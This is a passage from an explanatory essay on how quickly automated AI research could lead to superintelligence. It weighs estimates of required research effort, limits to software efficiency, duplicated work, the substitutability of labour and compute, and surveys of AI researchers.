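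The 1.6 million person-years also measure the labour OpenBrain uses rather than the progress it makes. Kokotajlo and Lifland's workforce figures imply that the lab has about 1,700 human researchers. Without AI, those researchers would need 114 years to make the progress that follows full automation. That is about 190,000 person-years, far less than the automated workforce does in October alone. In the scenario, most of the extra labour produces little because the copies duplicate one another's work and wait for compute.

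### Why Byrnes expects so little work

During the exchange, Byrnes guessed that the gap might be dozens or hundreds of person-years of research. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he lowered his guess to perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, which he expects to take zero to two calendar years. The three largest labs do 30 person-years of research in about two days.

However, Byrnes starts his count at a different point from Lifland. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, not from large language models, and he counts only the work that remains once this approach is clearly promising. Finding the approach and developing it that far could take much longer.

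Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design must be simple enough for a fairly small genome to encode, yet people with essentially the same design invented farming, computers and rockets. A machine with an equally general way of learning would not need a separate research project for every subject. When someone in the exchange suggested that superintelligence would take a lot of work because the world is complicated, he answered that language models can already explain injection moulding, although none of their developers worked on that subject specifically.

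Byrnes also thinks language models are a misleading guide to how progress would go. They became useful early because they imitate what people have written, but imitation helps less near the limits of human knowledge. An AI that had to work things out for itself would be unimpressive for longer, and by the time it could compete with language models, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. He compares such an AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to go far beyond it.

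He thinks compute would not slow this down much. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system, and that a training run would take a couple of weeks. He also cannot think of an obstacle that would let such a system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

A simple principle can still take a long time to turn into a good machine. The basic design of a language model fits on a few pages, but the labs have spent thousands of person-years improving it. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that this long series of improvements, to the extent it is real, comes from language models' dependence on data and compute, which brain-like AI would not share. Nobody can check this yet. By his own account, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has produced a simulation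 with practical uses.

### Why Lifland expects thousands of person-years

Lifland reasoned from the current pace of progress and his 2025 estimate of hundreds or low thousands of person-years of frontier research a year. He thought the gap between the first importantly useful AI and superintelligence was larger than one year of progress, though he was not more than 90% sure. After allowing for diminishing returns, scarce compute and duplicated work, he concluded that closing the gap must take at least thousands of person-years, and probably much more. He considered Byrnes's scenario possible, but put it at about the 95th percentile for speed.

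This minimum rises with the size of the labs. If the three largest labs were doing 5,300 person-years of research a year in the autumn of 2026, the same argument gives a minimum of more than 5,300 person-years. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the remaining progress will resemble recent progress, which Byrnes disputes.

Lifland expects fairly large changes in method before superintelligence, but he would bet heavily that transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, will remain central. If he is right, the history of language models is a reasonable guide to how much research separates automated researchers from superintelligence.

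Both estimates can be correct, because they describe different routes. Improving language models might take hundreds of thousands of person-years, while a new approach might need only 30 once somebody has it working. Automated researchers could try both, and the second would be faster if a new approach is easy to find.

### Would someone have found a better method already?

The historical total lets us quantify niplav's argument that a long, failed search for something better than deep learning is evidence against an alternative that is easy to find. If finding a better method takes W person-years of searching on average, and each person-year has the same small chance of success, then the chance of finding nothing in N person-years is e^(−N/W).

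| Average search needed (W, in person-years) | Chance that 1 million person-years find nothing | Chance that 10,000 person-years find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | almost zero | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 90% | 99.9% |

Most AI researchers were not looking for an alternative to deep learning. If the field grew steadily to its present size, about 85% of all its work was done after 2011, when deep learning was taking over, and much of that work improved or applied deep learning. Nobody has counted how many people searched for something different. A million person-years of failed searching would practically rule out a method that takes 100,000 to find, but if the search made up 1% of the total work, the second column applies, and the failure is only weak evidence against such a method.

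Researchers explored a wider range of ideas in the roughly 150,000 person-years of work before 2012, but on much slower computers. Neural networks looked unpromising to many researchers for decades, until there was enough data and compute to train large ones. Someone may have tried a better method in the 1980s and given up on it because they also lacked data and compute.

Byrnes notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. Counts of AI researchers also leave out much of this work, because it was neuroscience. The failure of these efforts suggests that a brain-like method is not easy to find either.

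Byrnes argued that a long search can miss a simple answer, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but he argued that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it together with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. A shorter proof may exist, but so far the example does not support the idea that hard searches end in simple answers.

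The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a problem for niplav's inference, because 167 years of human failure did not mean that AI would fail. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If forecasters can be wrong by nine years about when a precisely stated theorem will be proved, their estimates for superintelligence deserve little confidence.

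Even a long search might not take automated researchers much time. Anthropic's inference compute could theoretically support 390,000 automated workers. If they were as good as human researchers and had enough compute for experiments, they would do 10,000 person-years of research in nine days and a million in about two and a half years. Past failure to find a new method is therefore stronger evidence that humans won't find one soon than that automated researchers won't.

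### How far can software improve?

In their Forethought study of how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many years of progress AI software could make on fixed hardware before reaching its limits. They do not estimate how much research superintelligence requires.

Davidson and Houlden begin with human learning, which takes perhaps 10^24 computing operations over a lifetime. If the first automated researchers take 10^28 operations to train, they learn 10,000 times less efficiently than people. Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than the human brain.

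| Source of improvement beyond human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Extending the differences between more and less able people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
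| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper end to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat the total as 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

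The range is very uncertain, as they acknowledge. The first row alone spans four orders of magnitude and depends on the assumption that a rule for training language models also applies to brains. The largest measured efficiency gain they cite is only 100-fold, over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

Other researchers expect much less room for improvement. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Epoch AI's economic model GATE by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, which they consider far too low. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI doubt that a software intelligence explosion would produce even a tenfold improvement.

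The distance to the limit affects Davidson and Houlden's forecast long before software gets there. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, and progress then stops accelerating. That takes a tenfold gain in efficiency if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and a gain of about 460-fold if it is 16 orders of magnitude away.

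The other important input is the initial speed-up from full automation, which they put at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They assume software has recently doubled every three months, measured by how many extra researchers each improvement is worth. At the median speed-up, the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different inputs. In about 60% of them, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. The chance of more than three years of progress within four months was about 40%, and the chance of more than ten was about 10%. When they modelled AI speeding up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, though they also chose more optimistic inputs for that version. All these results assume that compute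 stays fixed, so there would be more progress if labs kept adding chips.

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. For six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A lab that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap in ability between each of these systems and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

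*AI 2027* requires twice that margin for superintelligence. If ability rises steadily with effective compute, getting there from top-expert level would take about four years of progress, at least for AI research itself. The simulations give a 57% chance of making three years of progress within one year, so the chance of making four would be somewhat lower. Four years is less than the 6 to 16 years of progress needed to reach the limits of software, but the estimate depends on a speculative conversion from compute to ability.

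## Why might extra research labour add less than its quantity suggests?

A hundred times as much research labour would probably speed up AI progress by much less than a hundred times. Researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work, they need compute to test their ideas, and a few of them may contribute far more than the rest. Depending on how much work they repeat, the gain from a hundredfold increase could range from about sixfold to a hundredfold. The evidence on compute is even less settled, because the first study of frontier labs produced two estimates with opposite implications.

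### Duplicated work

Suppose one researcher would need ten months to work out a promising idea. Ten researchers would need more than one month, because some would try the same variations and others would have to wait for a colleague's result before they knew what to try next. The duplication parameter λ covers both kinds of loss.

Nobody has measured λ for AI research, because the number of researchers has risen too smoothly to separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find. The published values are therefore assumptions. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses about 0.7 for an increase from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one from 4,000 to 200,000. This fall makes sense, because the first extra people can take up neglected ideas and later ones find fewer of them. Among forecasters who use a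 single value, the lowest is around 0.4, which apparently comes from studies of software engineering.

The next table shows what happens if AI suddenly supplies 100 times as much labour as before. The last column applies the growth model with r = 1.2, assuming that software efficiency doubled every nine months before the jump and that compute does not limit progress.

| λ | Initial speed-up from 100 times the labour | Labour needed for a tenfold speed-up | Model diverges after |
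|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 times | 316 times | 2.6 years |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 22 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times | 24 days |

The last column varies more than the first because duplication slows progress in two ways. It makes the initial jump smaller, and it reduces the gain from each later software improvement, since the extra copies that improvement makes possible also duplicate work.

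Duplication does not change whether progress accelerates in this example, because r is 1.2 in every row. Estimates of r come from past data, so they already include the duplication among human researchers, and lowering r again to allow for it would count it twice. But the past data contain no sudden hundredfold increases, and λ might be lower for a jump of that size.

Faster thinking avoids some of the loss. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish one step before choosing the next, so nobody has to guess what a colleague will find. Suppose progress is proportional to speed × copies^λ, and λ is 0.4. Then 100 copies at human speed make progress 6 times as fast as one human, ten copies at ten times human speed make progress 25 times as fast, and one copy at 100 times human speed makes progress 100 times as fast, although the total amount of labour is the same in all three cases.

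Whether extra labour comes from more copies or faster ones can matter more than the exact value of λ. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine 200,000 automated researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, which is 2,500 times as much labour as 4,000 human researchers provide. With λ = 0.4, this would speed up progress 23-fold if the whole increase came from extra copies, but 239-fold if a factor of 50 came from speed and the remaining factor of 50 from copies.

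A training run takes just as long however fast a researcher thinks, so one who thinks 50 times as fast as a person would wait the equivalent of nearly two years for a two-week experiment. Copies of one model may also be prone to having the same ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that automated researchers could match any individual human and still do worse than a human team because they think too much alike, but assume that developers have solved this problem. They also expect AI systems to share what they know more easily than people do. It is unclear which effect would be larger, so λ could be higher or lower for automated researchers than for humans.

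### How far can labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages double while the price of compute stays the same. If σ is 1, a lab minimising its costs will use twice as much compute per employee. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much. If σ is 0, compute per employee will stay the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful.

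The same number determines how much a lab gains from extra researchers when it cannot get more chips. In this table, labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

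If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits research. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input must be greater than 1, so with r = 1.9 labour's share would have to be more than about 53%. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could start an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

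### The evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the labs' choices. Their data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the periods they list add up to only 25.

For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu needed the number of staff, the amount of research compute and the price of each. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for most years at DeepMind and for 2016 to 2018 at OpenAI. The other wages are estimates from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using at the time.

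Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. They estimated it by dividing Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three, for every company in every year, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

The first specification estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell, so the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

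The second specification replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one and researchers therefore need bigger tests as the best models grow. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. The labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily use more staff instead. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

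Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Change from the main analysis | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

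They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimates of σ in the first column vary more than that suggests. With the different compute prices, σ falls below 1, which makes labour and compute complements. In the data since 2020, the estimate is above 1, but its standard error is 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

A σ just under 1 would be much less restrictive than it sounds. If labour and compute start out equally important and σ is 0.89, then 100 times the labour raises research output about sevenfold, compared with tenfold when σ is 1. Output has a ceiling, but it is more than 300 times the starting level. Compute would eventually limit an explosion, but a lab could make a great deal of progress first.

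Both specifications have serious problems. Labs bought more compute partly because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them, not just because chips became cheaper. The first specification treats the whole increase as a response to prices, so it probably overstates σ. Whitfill and Wu point out that if this specification were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate, but it falls sharply. The headcounts may bias the estimate in the other direction. If the share of researchers among the staff has fallen, compute per researcher has risen even more than measured, and σ should be higher.

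A more basic weakness of the second specification is that it assumes research compute is always a third of training compute, which implies that every lab can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The estimate therefore cannot reflect what happened when that number rose or fell, and depends entirely on how headcounts moved with wages, chip prices and the size of the models. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result could be badly wrong. They also treat all labour as equal in their data, so they cannot tell whether faster or better researchers would need fewer experiments.

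### Better software also makes experiments cheaper

A lab with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments if its algorithms improve. Suppose a test takes 1,000 chips for a day, and a better algorithm gets the same result with 500. The lab can now run twice as many tests. If the same algorithm also halves the chips needed to run an automated researcher, the lab can run twice as many researchers. Labour and experiments then grow in proportion, so σ hardly matters. Forethought's Eth and Davidson give an extreme example in which a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, so every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

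More efficient algorithms let labs run more experiments only if the size of a useful experiment stays the same. Labs usually use efficiency gains to build more capable models. If researchers must test new ideas on models close to the latest ones, the tests also use up the compute saved. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms therefore do not increase the number of frontier experiments a lab can run. The disagreement about compute is largely about how well small experiments predict results in large models.

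In the online discussion of *Slow corporations*, one participant suggests that a lab could aim for smaller models. If automated researchers designed everything for a training run of about 10^25 operations, they might give up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That is a large loss today, but a lab that progressed 20 times as fast would make up for it in under three months. Another participant doubts that researchers can learn enough from small models. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have led to reasoning models or AI systems that use tools, because GPT-2 was too weak for either method to show any benefit.

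OpenAI's success in predicting some properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models only partly supports the first view, because OpenAI was predicting how well a known method would work at a larger scale. Before committing a large training run to a new method, researchers need to know whether it will work at that scale, which is harder to tell from a small model.

Eth and Davidson also expect abundant labour to get more out of each experiment. Automated researchers could look for bugs before a run starts, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. But a lab can make most of these gains only once. If three quarters of its experiments are wasted, eliminating the waste quadruples the number of useful experiments, and further care can't increase it any more. A lab could also shift towards research that needs little compute, such as better prompts and tools around a finished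 model. Eth and Davidson even consider a return to AI systems that developers design explicitly, without training. They accept that a lab might make slower progress this way than if it had enough chips.

### The time needed to train new models

Even a lab with enough compute has to wait while each new model trains. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because labs could shorten their training runs. They also point out that today's long training runs are partly a choice, since a lab weighs the benefit of finishing early against the price of compute. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date before it is finished.

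To estimate the delay roughly, suppose that the first training run takes two months and that each generation brings the 30-fold efficiency gain in Eth and Davidson's example, which makes the next run a third as long. All the training runs together would then take only three months, however many there were. If the runs never became shorter, the total would depend on how far software can improve. An improvement of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, would take 4 to 11 generations, or roughly 8 to 22 months. With only a threefold gain per generation, the same improvement would take about two to six years.

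These delays are long compared with a take-off of a few months, but short compared with the decades in some slower forecasts. Eth and Davidson concede that a lab may not be able to keep shortening its training runs for very long while also improving its models.

### If a few researchers make most of the progress

A headcount treats all researchers as equal, so it can understate or overstate the value of AI labour. Suppose the best 1% of the 5,300 researchers at the three largest labs are responsible for half of the labs' progress. Each of these 53 people then contributes as much as 50 average researchers. A thousand automated researchers at their level would increase the headcount by only 19%, but would do more than nine times as much research as the labs do now.

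A copy at the level of the other 99% would do only about half the work of an average researcher, so a thousand of them would add less than 10% to the labs' research. If Tadepalli is right that many weak researchers cannot replace one Alec Radford, even a million such copies might not be enough to replace him.

Nobody knows how much of the labs' progress comes from a few researchers, and counts of papers per author are a poor guide. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a future lab with 4,000 researchers and engineers would employ perhaps a fifth of the world's best 1,000 researchers and engineers, and that most of its other staff would be more like typical technology workers. If labs have been growing mostly by hiring such workers, their effective research effort has grown more slowly than their headcount, and estimates of r based on headcounts are too low.

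### A company with slow researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate how much all these limits would hold back an automated lab by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute but different amounts of time to use it. They first ask how much less a lab could do with worse labour, rather than how much more it could do with better labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
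|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a frontier lab | typical mix at a fast-growing lab | world's best 100 |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total compute (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

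NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab. AutomatedCorp represents the same lab after it has automated its research. Its staff think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50 years. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by roughly as much as AutomatedCorp does, but in the opposite direction.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain what is special about the speed and number of today's human researchers.

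One possible reason is that labour and compute are complements. Greenblatt and Lifland compare research to growing wheat with land and water: a farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less, but one with 100 times as much would harvest little more. The effect depends on σ. Under their own assumptions about duplication, and ignoring differences in ability, SlowCorp has about 1/154 of NormalCorp's effective labour, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much as NormalCorp. The next table again assumes that labour and compute are equally important at NormalCorp.

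| σ | SlowCorp is slower than NormalCorp by | AutomatedCorp is faster than NormalCorp by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 12 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 47 times |

The two steps are about equal only when σ is close to 1. Greenblatt's guesses of 10 and 20 fit that case fairly well, but the thought experiment cannot show that σ is in fact close to 1. If σ were 0.5, SlowCorp would make almost no progress, and AutomatedCorp would progress only twice as fast as NormalCorp.

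Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If labour and compute had to be in a particular balance, such a large change should have upset it, so they doubt that today's labs happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping. A commenter on *Slow corporations* objects that compute may be the wrong measure, since the number of experiments near the frontier has grown far less. Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ on the same point.

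The comparison has other weaknesses. People may get much less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because they need time to get started, which would make SlowCorp look worse for a reason that has little to do with AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mainly replaces average ones with better ones. If the best few people matter most, SlowCorp's loss is larger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Nobody has developed methods for a company with 625,000 chips per researcher. If researchers had always been as slow as SlowCorp's, companies would probably rely much more on automated searches and would cope better than SlowCorp.

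Greenblatt and Lifland answer such objections by imagining aliens who have always had researchers as slow and limited in ability as SlowCorp's. The aliens could use the same arguments to doubt that human-speed researchers would add much, and they would presumably be wrong. Without direct evidence about where diminishing returns set in, we have no reason to think they begin at exactly the human level. This is a good reason not to be confident that AutomatedCorp would gain very little, but it is not evidence for a particular speed-up.

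AutomatedCorp's compute budget also shows how scarce experiments would become. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that it could train a model at roughly the level of GPT-4 with about 15,000 chip-hours. If it used a fifth of its compute to run its researchers and the rest for experiments of this size, it could run 4.7 million such experiments in a calendar year. That is about 23 per automated researcher, or one for every two years of that researcher's working time. The researchers would have to spend most of their time thinking, analysing earlier results and running much smaller tests.

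### What AI researchers think half the effort would have cost

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked AI researchers how much less progress in AI capabilities they would expect if "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research" over the past decade. It gave the example of 500 researchers instead of 1,000, all of the same quality. The median answer was 25% less.

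AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021, and 738 responded. Each respondent received only some of the questions, so fewer than 738 answered this one. The survey included similar questions about other inputs.

| Change over the past decade or a similar period | Median reduction in progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
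| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The hardware question involves a larger change than the others, because compute would have ended up four times as expensive. If each doubling of the price had the same proportional effect, one doubling would have reduced progress by about 37%, which is still more than the loss from having half as many researchers.

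The 25% is consistent with strong duplication, but also with none. If duplication explains all of it, then half the effort producing 75% of the progress implies an exponent on labour of about 0.4, the lowest of the common values of λ. With that exponent, 100 times as many researchers would speed up progress only about sevenfold. Without duplication, a field with fewer researchers would have worked through its easier ideas more slowly and had more of them left at the end of the decade, so halving the effort would still have cut progress by less than half.

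The growth model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that λ is 1, software efficiency doubled every nine months for ten years, and r is 3.8, the value based on the worldwide researcher count. Halving the research flow throughout the decade would have reduced the total from 13.3 doublings to 10, a loss of 25%. With r = 1.9, the loss would have been 14%. We therefore cannot tell from the median answer whether work is being duplicated or ideas are getting harder to find.

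*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from 2023 that repeated the questions. It received responses from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted. Respondents again thought that smaller falls in computing costs would have reduced progress most. They thought that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. But individual answers varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.
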